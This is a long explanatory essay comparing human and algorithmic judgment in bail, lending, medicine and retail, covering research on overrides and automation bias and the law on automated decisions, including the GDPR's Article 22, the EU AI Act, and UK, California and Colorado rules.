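The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 comparisons of this kind in a 1954 book and found that the formulas did at least as well as the experts in nearly all of them. In 1996, Grove and Meehl reported almost the same result for 136 comparisons in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. Grove, Zald and colleagues found in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially more accurate in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts were substantially more accurate in only 6–16%.

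People are good at collecting facts but worse at combining them. A formula gives a missed payment the same weight every time, while a loan officer may treat it as serious in one file and overlook it in the next.

Working conditions also affect how well people predict compared with algorithms. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) replicated, under similar conditions, an earlier finding that members of the public predicted reoffending as accurately as an algorithm. On three other datasets, however, the algorithms were more accurate. The gap was especially large when participants were not told immediately whether each answer was right. Algorithms were also more accurate when both they and the participants had more information about each defendant. Judges work under similar, harder conditions, because they have long files and may wait months to learn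 what a defendant did.

### The broken leg

Meehl also described a case where a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the movies tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. We should ignore the formula, which doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to have affected its data.

The broken leg is a good reason to depart from the formula because it is easy to verify and almost settles the question. Most facts that make a case feel special are weaker reasons. A loan officer may notice that an applicant is nervous, which the model can't see, but nervousness may have little to do with repayment. If the officer refuses the loan, he or she won't find out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

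Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 800 are right. In 20 cases, the recommendation is wrong because of a rare, decisive fact that the model doesn't take into account (a "broken leg"). A reviewer who overrides only those 20 raises the number of correct decisions to 820. Another reviewer also overrides 100 cases that merely feel unusual, where the model is right 80% of the time. That corrects 20 more errors but creates 80 new ones, so the total falls to 760.

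A reviewer's overrides help only if they are right more often than the recommendations they replace. For yes-or-no decisions where both kinds of error are equally bad, more than half of the overrides must be right. If the model is right 80% of the time overall, the reviewer has to pick out a group of cases in which the model is usually wrong.

### Judges who set bail

Bail is a useful test because a judge's decision depends largely on predicting what a defendant will do if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges in New York City with a machine-learning model. The comparison was difficult because nobody can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released, a problem known as selective labels.

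Their solution relied on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random, so that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers know how all 90 defendants released by the lenient judge behaved. They let the model choose the ten riskiest to jail, then count the offenses among the remaining 80. They can compare that count with the offenses among the strict judge's released defendants, because there are also 80 of them.

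This comparison favored the model, but it can only test adding detentions to a lenient judge's decisions. To simulate replacing all the judges, Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved, using released defendants with similar files. In that simulation, the model reduced crime (mainly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These figures would be too favorable if judges had detained people for good reasons missing from the files.

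A judge who sees a model's recommendation might still improve on it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), using 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The city's tool adds up points for facts such as age and prior arrests, then recommends release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of release recommendations and 54% of detention recommendations, or 18% overall.

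Some judges may override a prediction they agree with because they want to release more people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They used differences among judges to estimate what would happen if courts released everybody below a given score. On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct (missing court or a new arrest) by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by overriding at random.

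The strong and weak judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked alike on the facts it used, but they used other facts differently. In a survey, the weak judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the strong ones to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The court records show that weak judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and treated vivid but uninformative events as reasons to override. After hearing the case of someone accused of a serious violent offense while on release, they became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.

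The estimates are too imprecise for a court to reliably identify its best judges and let only them override the model. Strong and weak judges had similar experience and political affiliations, although the strong ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The judges generally decided from a written report, before a video hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes. The study therefore can't show whether they would have done better after a proper conversation with the defendant.

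### Managers who override a stocking model

Businesses can check overrides more easily because they can see whether a product sells. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* describes a study of a car-parts retailer that supplies nearly half a million parts but can fit only about 25,000 in an average store. A model recommends what each store should stock, and a few managers can change the recommendations.

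In the product category the researchers studied, managers overrode 48% of the recommendations. They made the right decision 53% of the time, failed to correct a likely error in about 10% of cases, and overrode the model when they probably shouldn't have in 38%. On these figures, about four in five overrides were mistakes, and always following the model would have been right roughly 80% of the time. The article does not explain how the researchers decided which choices were right, so the comparison between the managers and the model is only rough.

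The managers did better where the model lacked information. Their overrides improved decisions about new products, which had little sales history, and about products with volatile demand. They overrode the model somewhat more often in these cases. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand-new part than for one on sale for five years.

Overrides made decisions worse at independently owned stores. The owners worried about cash and suspected that the model was a sales ploy. Managers overrode the model no more often for these stores than for company stores, but 37% of their overrides were downward, compared with 7% for company stores. Many of the parts they removed would probably have sold. The problem was pressure from the owners, which better forecasting skills would not have fixed. The researchers suggest changing the owners' incentives, for example by letting them pay for parts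 only after the parts sell.

### People and AI together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23. This shortfall was slightly larger in tasks that involved choosing among fixed options, as most loan and bail decisions do.

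The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were more accurate, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was. One experiment used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People classified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with help, which was still below the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

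The pattern persists with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the 2024 review. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the studies differed in other ways that might explain this. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis also excludes simple predictive models, so the 2024 review remains the closer guide to tools like credit scores.

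In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw an AI assistant's answers with citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. But on the 192 questions that three physicians had each rated, the assistant alone was right about 88% of the time, so the physicians might have scored higher by copying all of its answers.

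The citations made physicians more willing to accept both good and bad advice. When the assistant was right and the physician wrong, physicians switched to its answer 77% of the time if they thought a citation supported it and 34% if they didn't. When the assistant was wrong, physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported the assistant's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. These numbers are small, and the assistant used Llama-4 Scout, which was well behind the leading models of 2026.

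*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians with a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and physicians without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians. In a 2026 trial by Everett and others, AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether it gave the first or second opinion, but *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that the collaboration was not clearly better than AI alone.

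The 2024 trial used written cases, in which someone had already decided what to ask the patient and recorded the answers. A model that does well on such cases may still depend on a physician to notice, for example, that a patient is limping.

### Why reviewers miss errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite contrary information. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and others in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

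| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a good medical system's would be, so the experiment measures how people respond to bad advice, not how often it would harm patients.

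*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a 2026 trial in which the AI model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12 of those, pathologists changed a correct diagnosis to match the model's wrong one. That is 10% of the observations in which the model was wrong, but 0.2% of all observations. The overall rate is low largely because the model was rarely wrong, so reviewers with the same habits would change more correct diagnoses to wrong ones if they used a less accurate model.

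Time pressure worsens the effects of wrong AI suggestions. In a pathology experiment described in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts dropped a correct judgment for a wrong AI suggestion in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Hurrying them did not change that rate, but it left their estimates further from the truth. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports research showing that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot on their minds. If an agency expects a caseworker to review 100 scores in a morning, it will get little real checking.

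Reviewers also need information that the model lacks. Someone who sees only the score and the data behind it cannot discover a relevant fact missing from that data, such as a broken leg. They can still reconsider how the model weighed the data, but formulas are usually better at this than people.

Some reviewers notice an error but have reasons not to act on it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in marginal cases. The results are consistent with recommendations changing the consequences a judge faces for a decision, such as blame for releasing someone against the tool's advice.

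Public attention can add to the pressure without improving decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon after, and misconduct rates changed little.

### Whether oversight rules do harm

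In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make matters worse by legitimizing flawed tools. An agency can answer doubts about a tool's accuracy or fairness by promising that a person will make the final decision. This reassures the public and shifts blame to the front-line worker without improving the tool.

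In the Loomis case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged doubts about COMPAS risk scores but allowed their use, partly because judges remain free to disagree with them. US immigration officers could also override the risk tool used in detention decisions. When the tool stopped recommending release in June 2017, its recommendations of detention became much more common, but officers became only slightly more likely to override them. Supervisors then became more likely to overrule officers who did want to release someone.

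Defenders of human review can reply that it fails when institutions set it up badly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists conditions for effective oversight. Reviewers must know that they may override the system, and their training should include cases the system is known to get wrong. They need to see how certain each output is and which factors led to it. Overriding should not harm their careers, as it might if managers judged them by the number of cases they closed.

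The best evidence for this reply comes from a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania, where a technical fault gave call screeners some wrong risk scores. In 2020 De-Arteaga and others found that the screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. The screeners did not depend on the score because they had heard the caller's allegations and could look up the family's records. The car-parts managers also did better when they knew things the model didn't, and worse when store owners pressured them.

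There is less evidence for training reviewers on known errors. The mammogram experiment started with ten correct suggestions, so it can't show how radiologists would have behaved if they had seen some mistakes first. None of these studies tested all the conditions together.

The reply is a stronger answer to Green's claim about what people can do than to his claim about legitimacy. Good call screeners can catch some wrong scores, but a law that merely requires "human review" does not make an agency hire them or give them time. Green proposes that before using a tool, agencies should have to show that it is appropriate and that the planned oversight works. Supporters of well-designed review could accept this.

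### Situations the data do not cover

In *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?*, Felin and Sako make a broader case for human judgment. They argue that models learn from past data and so can't reason well about situations unlike the past, whereas people can reject what the data seem to show, form a causal theory, and run an experiment to get new data. Felin and Sako call this "counter-to-data" reasoning. Their example is Airbnb, whose founders believed that strangers would stay in one another's homes if a website could make them trust each other. Investors and lodging experts saw no evidence for this, and the founders produced it by building the website.

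Part of Felin and Sako's argument is out of date. They cite simple puzzles that language models failed, including ARC, a test of abstract reasoning on which people still beat OpenAI's o3 model in December 2024. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *Claude Opus 5*, verified a score of 97.5% on the first version of that test. AI systems that search for current news can also forecast some new events about as well as prediction markets do, so dependence on past data limits AI less than Felin and Sako suggest.

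Airbnb is also a success chosen in hindsight. To know whether founders should ignore the data, we would have to count the founders who ignored it and failed, just as we have to count a judge's bad overrides along with the good ones. Felin and Sako do cite broader research, which found that venture capitalists who rely on data tend to back startups that resemble earlier ones and are less likely to become major successes. In another study they cite, disagreement among human judges was the best predictor of a startup's eventual value, but a model could use that disagreement as an input.

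The override studies support a narrower version of their view, that people can reason beyond the data but don't always recognize when to do so. Managers improved on the stocking model for new products, which had little past data, and the best bail judges made good use of facts the algorithm lacked. But most bail judges had access to the same facts and used them badly.

Airbnb's founders also changed the situation and watched what happened, which a reviewer usually can't do. A loan officer who overrides a score is still making a prediction about the same applicant. A bank could come closer to what the founders did by lending to a random share of the applicants its model would refuse, which would test the model without requiring anyone to predict better than it does.

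## Decisions that ethics and law reserve for people

Suppose such a test showed that a bank's model made fewer mistakes than its loan officers on every kind of application. Some philosophers and legal scholars think there could still be reasons to let the officers decide, because accuracy is not the only thing that matters. Several laws also entitle people to a human decision or a human review, whether or not the human would be more accurate.

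### Whether any decision should be closed to computers

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was alarmed that some psychiatrists saw it as the beginning of automated therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers should not do the work of judges or psychiatrists even if they could. He thought a computer might sometimes reach the correct decision, but on grounds that no person should accept, because it has not lived a human life and can't understand one as a person can.

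In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), the philosopher James Moor treated a computer's competence as an empirical question, which people should settle by examining its record on each kind of decision. If a computer diagnosed a disease much better than doctors did, a rule that only doctors may diagnose it would lead to avoidable deaths. Moor's one exception was that people should decide their own basic goals and values, and which of them matter most.

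Under Moor's rule, people at the bank would have to decide how to weigh a needless refusal against a default, but they could leave the rest to software. This division is hard to maintain in practice because less obvious choices, such as which outcome to predict, also depend on values. Wang and colleagues point out that government agencies often don't realize they are handing policy-making to a developer when they buy a decision system.

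Moor's test also doesn't fully answer Weizenbaum, because it measures results. Someone who believes a prison sentence is wrong unless the judge understood what it would do to the prisoner won't be persuaded by a model's good record. But that person has to accept that more people may be wrongly imprisoned as a result, and Weizenbaum's argument gives no way to decide how many would be too many.

### A hearing and reasons

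In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that New York could not stop someone's welfare payments without first offering a hearing. Recipients had to be able to speak in person and question witnesses against them. An impartial official then had to give reasons for the decision and identify the evidence behind it.

Hearings can correct mistakes, but people also value being heard and given reasons. An official who listens to a woman and tells her why she is losing her benefits treats her as someone who is owed an explanation, even if nothing she says changes the result.

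A computer can make the first decision even where people have a right to reasons or a hearing. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, US lenders must give applicants the main reasons for a refusal, whether a person or a program made the decision. A simple program can report exactly which facts lowered a score, while a loan officer may give a reason he thought of only afterwards. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court treated hearings mainly as a way to prevent errors. It weighed what the person stood to lose, how much an extra procedure would reduce mistakes, and what it would cost the government, and it allowed an agency to stop disability payments before holding a hearing.

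A list of reasons explains how the score was calculated, but not why those facts should count against the applicant. If she objects that her missed payments date from a month in hospital, she needs someone who can listen and set the rule aside. The argument therefore supports giving her access to such a person, but it doesn't require a person to make every first decision.

### Decision-makers who could be judged themselves

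Law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson make a more political argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They think that in a democracy, people who pass certain kinds of judgment on others should be vulnerable to the same kind of judgment. A juror who convicts someone today could be a defendant next year. A computer can't go to prison, so it can't meet this condition, however accurate its verdicts are.

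This argument doesn't depend on any current weakness of AI, but many human decision-makers also couldn't change places with the people they judge. An immigration officer who is a citizen can't be deported, and a wealthy judge is unlikely ever to be jailed for being unable to afford bail. If such officials may still decide these cases, the possibility of changing places is at most one consideration among several.

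Legislators who approve a tax-fraud model have a reason to choose a fair one, because it will score their own tax returns too. A defender of automation could cite this, but it only partly replaces what Brennan-Marquez and Henderson want, which is for whoever decides a case to imagine being the person judged. The legislators never look at a particular taxpayer's case. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument is strongest for criminal trials, where the state condemns a person as well as managing a risk, and much weaker for a credit-card limit.

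### Individual justice

Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, defends human discretion in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022) as a means to *individual justice*, the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits and not by generalizing from other cases. A predictive model can't assess cases this way. When it gives an applicant a 15% risk of default, that figure is based on what happened to people with similar files.

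An old objection is that people generalize too. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that nearly every judgment about an individual rests on generalizations, even the judgments that feel most personal. A loan officer who trusts an applicant because she answers questions directly relies on a belief about people who answer directly. But the officer, unlike a model, can consider a fact that nobody thought of when the rules were written, although the bail studies found that many officials use this freedom badly.

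Binns also sees a conflict between individual justice and equal treatment. Suppose a bank refers applicants to an officer only when its model is uncertain. One applicant with a 45% risk explains that she is about to inherit a house, and the officer approves her loan. Another with a 55% risk is also about to inherit a house, but the software refuses him without anyone asking about his circumstances. The referral rule may reduce errors overall, but it gives individual attention to some people and denies it to others for reasons unrelated to how much they need it.

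The law professor Aziz Huq doubts that any of these arguments justify a general right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he notes that every machine decision involves many human ones, such as which data to use and which outcome to predict, and that human reasoning can be as hard to inspect as a model's. He would prefer a right to a well-calibrated machine decision that also respects due process, privacy and equality.

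Such a right would be difficult for one person to enforce. Calibration can only be measured across many predictions, so an applicant can't tell from her own refusal whether the bank's 15% was right. A regulator with access to thousands of cases could check, and would have to keep checking as the model aged. Huq's proposal would therefore rely on a regulator, rather than the individual, to enforce the right. This may produce better decisions, but it gives the person who was refused nobody to talk to about the decision.

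### Seven objections to predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues argue for a presumption against predictive optimization because these systems fail to deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that their developers promise. They consider this failure enough to make the systems illegitimate, without claiming that people have a right to a human decision. They make seven objections.

| Objection | Example | Could a better model meet it? |
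|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student is likely to drop out because he is moving to another city, so extra tutoring won't help | No, because someone has to test what each action does |
| The measured outcome differs from the real goal | Arrests stand in for crimes | Only if someone measures a better outcome |
| The training data differ from the cases decided | In some places that use one US bail tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data | Partly, with local data and recalibration |
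| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A model with two features nearly matched COMPAS, which had access to 137 | Partly, if it has new information |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | COMPAS had different false-positive rates for different groups | Only if it predicts almost perfectly |
| People can't effectively contest decisions | Defendants can't correct wrong information that COMPAS uses | Partly, because a simple model is easier to explain, but appeals still need staff |
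| People change their behavior to suit the model | A proposed kidney-transplant score would have given patients a reason to neglect their kidneys | Partly, if it uses facts that are hard to manipulate |

The fifth objection follows from arithmetic. Suppose a calibrated model sorts borrowers into a high-risk group, of whom 60% default, and a low-risk group, of whom 20% do. In one town, 50 of 100 borrowers are labeled high-risk. Sixty of the 100 will repay, and 20 of those 60 have the high-risk label, a false-positive rate of 33%. In another town, 20 of 100 borrowers are labeled high-risk. Seventy-two will repay, and eight of them have the label, a rate of 11%. The label means a 60% chance of default in both towns, but borrowers who will repay are three times as likely to get it in the first town. Adjusting the model to equalize the two false-positive rates would generally make its probabilities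 wrong in at least one town.

According to Wang and colleagues, technical fixes can't remove any of the seven problems. That is partly true by definition, because they say each change they recommend, such as running experiments on the effects of decisions or using simple models that people can understand, moves a system away from predictive optimization. A bank that made all these changes might still have a useful automated system, but it would not be the kind they condemn.

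They found concrete evidence for six of the seven objections to COMPAS, but the evidence for all seven objections to Velogica, the life-insurance tool, was only partial or circumstantial. They attribute many such gaps to secrecy and a lack of published research. These gaps are a good reason to make developers prove their case, since outsiders can't examine what a company won't disclose, but they don't show that every secret system is faulty.

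Several of the objections also apply to people. Judges, like models, more often know who was arrested than who committed a crime, and no one can foresee a spur-of-the-moment offense. Wang and colleagues accept that a system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. One alternative they suggest is a partial lottery, which picks at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. It could suit research grants or college places, but they doubt it would suit bail.

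They also explain why a decision needs more justification when a government makes it, when the person can't go elsewhere, when the consequences are severe, and when it imposes a burden instead of handing out an opportunity. Pretrial detention meets all four conditions, while a travel agency's use of a model to choose who sees an advertisement meets none. The conditions also fit the arguments for a hearing and for judges who could themselves be judged, because those arguments are strongest when a court is deciding whether to lock someone up.

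### Article 22 of the GDPR

Laws on automated decisions differ in when they apply, what counts as human involvement, and what the affected person can demand. The most influential is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which took effect in 2018.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The article forbids such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorized by a law that protects the person's interests, or based on the person's explicit consent. When the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view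 and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

A bank in the EU may therefore be able to refuse a loan automatically if it can show that automation is necessary for the contract, but it must involve a person if the applicant asks. Other articles of the GDPR require the bank to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the decision.

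Before 2023 it was unclear whether Article 22 also covered a company that only calculates scores. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, gave a woman a poor score, and a lender refused her a loan. When she asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but called the details a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023, ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores. The Court of Justice reasoned that if only the bank's final step counted, applicants would have no effective protection, because the bank would not know how the score was made and SCHUFA would not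 have to explain it. The Court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even when nobody has objected.

The judgment affects any score that officially only advises. Article 22 still applies when a loan officer makes the final decision but nearly always follows the score. The Court didn't set a percentage for when officers draw "strongly" on a score, so a lender whose officers follow it in 70% of cases can't be sure whether they do.

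In February 2025, a second judgment, on the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, clarified what an explanation must contain. A mobile-phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month. The Court ruled that she was entitled to understand which of her data had been used and how. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but the agency could, for example, tell her how different data would have changed the result. If the agency claims a trade secret, a court or regulator must weigh that claim against her right to know.

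### The Uber fine

On August 21, 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking Article 22 and for telling drivers too little about its automated decisions. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covers events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

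The authority found that Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings, and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while they were blocked. The French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the blocks and removals counted as automated decisions because no human took part in them.

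Uber has appealed and disputes some of the facts. It denies ever automating a permanent removal, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966m for automating driver suspensions*. It also considers the fine disproportionate, partly because it removed only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That number covers one year and leaves out the temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, so it doesn't show how many drivers the case affected.

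The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, compared with a legal maximum of 4%, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. Uber may not have to pay all of it. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found courts had annulled, or companies were still challenging, nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then.

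Article 22 is harder to apply when a company has an employee click "confirm" on each suspension than when no human is involved. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in an earlier lawsuit that Uber had not shown that its staff played more than a symbolic part in removing several drivers for alleged fraud. In draft guidance from March 2025, the Dutch authority similarly said that reviewers must have real power to overrule the software and must use it when they should.

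Article 22 also doesn't depend on whether a system predicts anything. A rule that removes every driver with a customer rating below 4.5 stars would be covered, even though the rating describes past trips and the rule involves no forecast or machine learning. This makes the article wider than Wang and colleagues' category of predictive optimization, but it is narrower in another way because it doesn't apply when a person has a genuine part in the decision, even if the forecast they use is worthless.

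### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. The new version would list the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and would make clear that a company may automate a decision even if a person could have made it. A bank could then rely on the contract exception without showing that its loan officers couldn't make the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that this would move away from a ban with limited exceptions.

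The change may not happen. The member states' first compromise draft appeared to leave it out, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Neither Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* nor The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* mentions Article 22 among the changes the Council supports. This fits EDRi's account but doesn't confirm it, because both are short summaries and may omit some changes. The European Parliament still had to agree its own position before negotiations could start, and the existing article applies until a new law replaces it.

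### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 contains the clearest ban on a type of prediction. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that assess the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling" of that person or on their personality traits. The preamble lists nationality, place of residence, number of children, level of debt and type of car as examples of characteristics that can't justify such a judgment on their own. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime.

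In the AI Act's ban, "solely" refers to a prediction made without evidence of criminal activity, whereas in Article 22 of the GDPR it refers to a decision made without a person. A police force therefore can't make a forbidden score legal by having an officer approve it. The ban would apply even to a highly accurate model. According to the preamble, the ban is based on the presumption of innocence, under which people should be judged on what they have actually done.

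The Act allows many other systems but regulates them as *high-risk*. These include AI used for credit scoring, hiring and dismissal, public benefits, and most predictions of reoffending that are not based on profiling alone. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. The organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

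This duty requires a person to supervise the system but not to make each decision. A bank could let software refuse thousands of applications a day while a trained employee watches the results and can intervene. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where generally nobody may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it. Someone harmed by a decision based on most kinds of high-risk system can also demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

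The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. According to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026), they will now apply from December 2, 2027, to uses such as credit and hiring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The EU has not delayed the ban on crime prediction. Until the high-risk rules apply, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the main protection for a loan applicant.

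### Looser rules in the United Kingdom

After leaving the EU, the United Kingdom kept a version of the GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version with four new articles that permit most automated decisions if the organization provides safeguards. A company can now rely on its own legitimate interests as the legal basis, whereas in the EU it would need one of the three exceptions, as Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains.

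The safeguards resemble those of the GDPR. The company must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them give their views, have a person intervene and contest the result. Fully automating decisions that use sensitive data still generally requires explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so a token signature should not be enough to take a decision out of that category. When organizations judge whether a person's involvement was meaningful, they must consider how far profiling determined the result. Ministers may also make regulations that specify whether involvement counts as meaningful in particular cases. That power could make the law clearer, but a minister could also use it to classify a fairly superficial review as meaningful.

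Under these rules, a British lender could automatically refuse the woman with a 15% risk, but would then have to offer her a human review. Mills & Reeve warn that Uber's treatment of its drivers might have been illegal in the UK, because a company that relies on legitimate interests must still provide the safeguards.

### California and Colorado

The United States has no general federal law on automated decisions, but several states have written their own. California's privacy regulator adopted rules for businesses that use technology to "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making in significant decisions about finance, housing, education, work or healthcare. Businesses must comply from January 1, 2027. The underlying privacy law exempts much of the data that banks handle under federal rules, so the California rules may affect employers and landlords more than lenders.

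These rules define human involvement unusually precisely. According to Taft, Stettinius & Hollister's *Reminder* (2026), the reviewer must know how to interpret the output and use it in the decision, analyze it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A manager who approves 200 rejections in an hour would probably not meet the analysis requirement.

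If no reviewer meets this standard, the business must give notice before it uses the technology, explain its logic in plain language on request, and let people opt out. Opting out is a stronger right than an appeal because it takes effect before the decision. But a business can generally avoid offering an opt-out by letting people appeal to a qualified person, and there are other exceptions for some hiring and employment decisions. Many businesses will probably choose the appeal, because an opt-out requires them to run a second process without the technology.

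California went further for discipline and dismissal. On September 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, whose main duties take effect on July 1, 2027. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision. The National Law Review reports that the reviewer may use the data that produced the output or other information, such as personnel files and work samples. The employer must tell the employee about the system and the review, and describe the data on request.

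The choice of data could weaken the review, because a reviewer who checks only the software's data will miss any facts left out of it. Enforcement is also limited, since workers can't sue for lost wages under the act, though they can seek civil penalties of $500 per violation on the state's behalf. The act excludes gig workers, so it wouldn't protect drivers in the position of the French drivers who complained about Uber.

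Colorado's SB 26-189, signed in May 2026, replaced an earlier AI law that had not yet taken effect. From January 1, 2027, it covers technology that "materially influences" consequential decisions. This threshold is lower than California's, so the law can cover a score that a person reads before deciding. Within 30 days of an unfavorable decision, the organization must describe the technology's role in plain language. The person affected can ask to see and correct certain data, and can request a meaningful human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". That qualification could let companies argue that review would cost too much, most likely where they make the most decisions.

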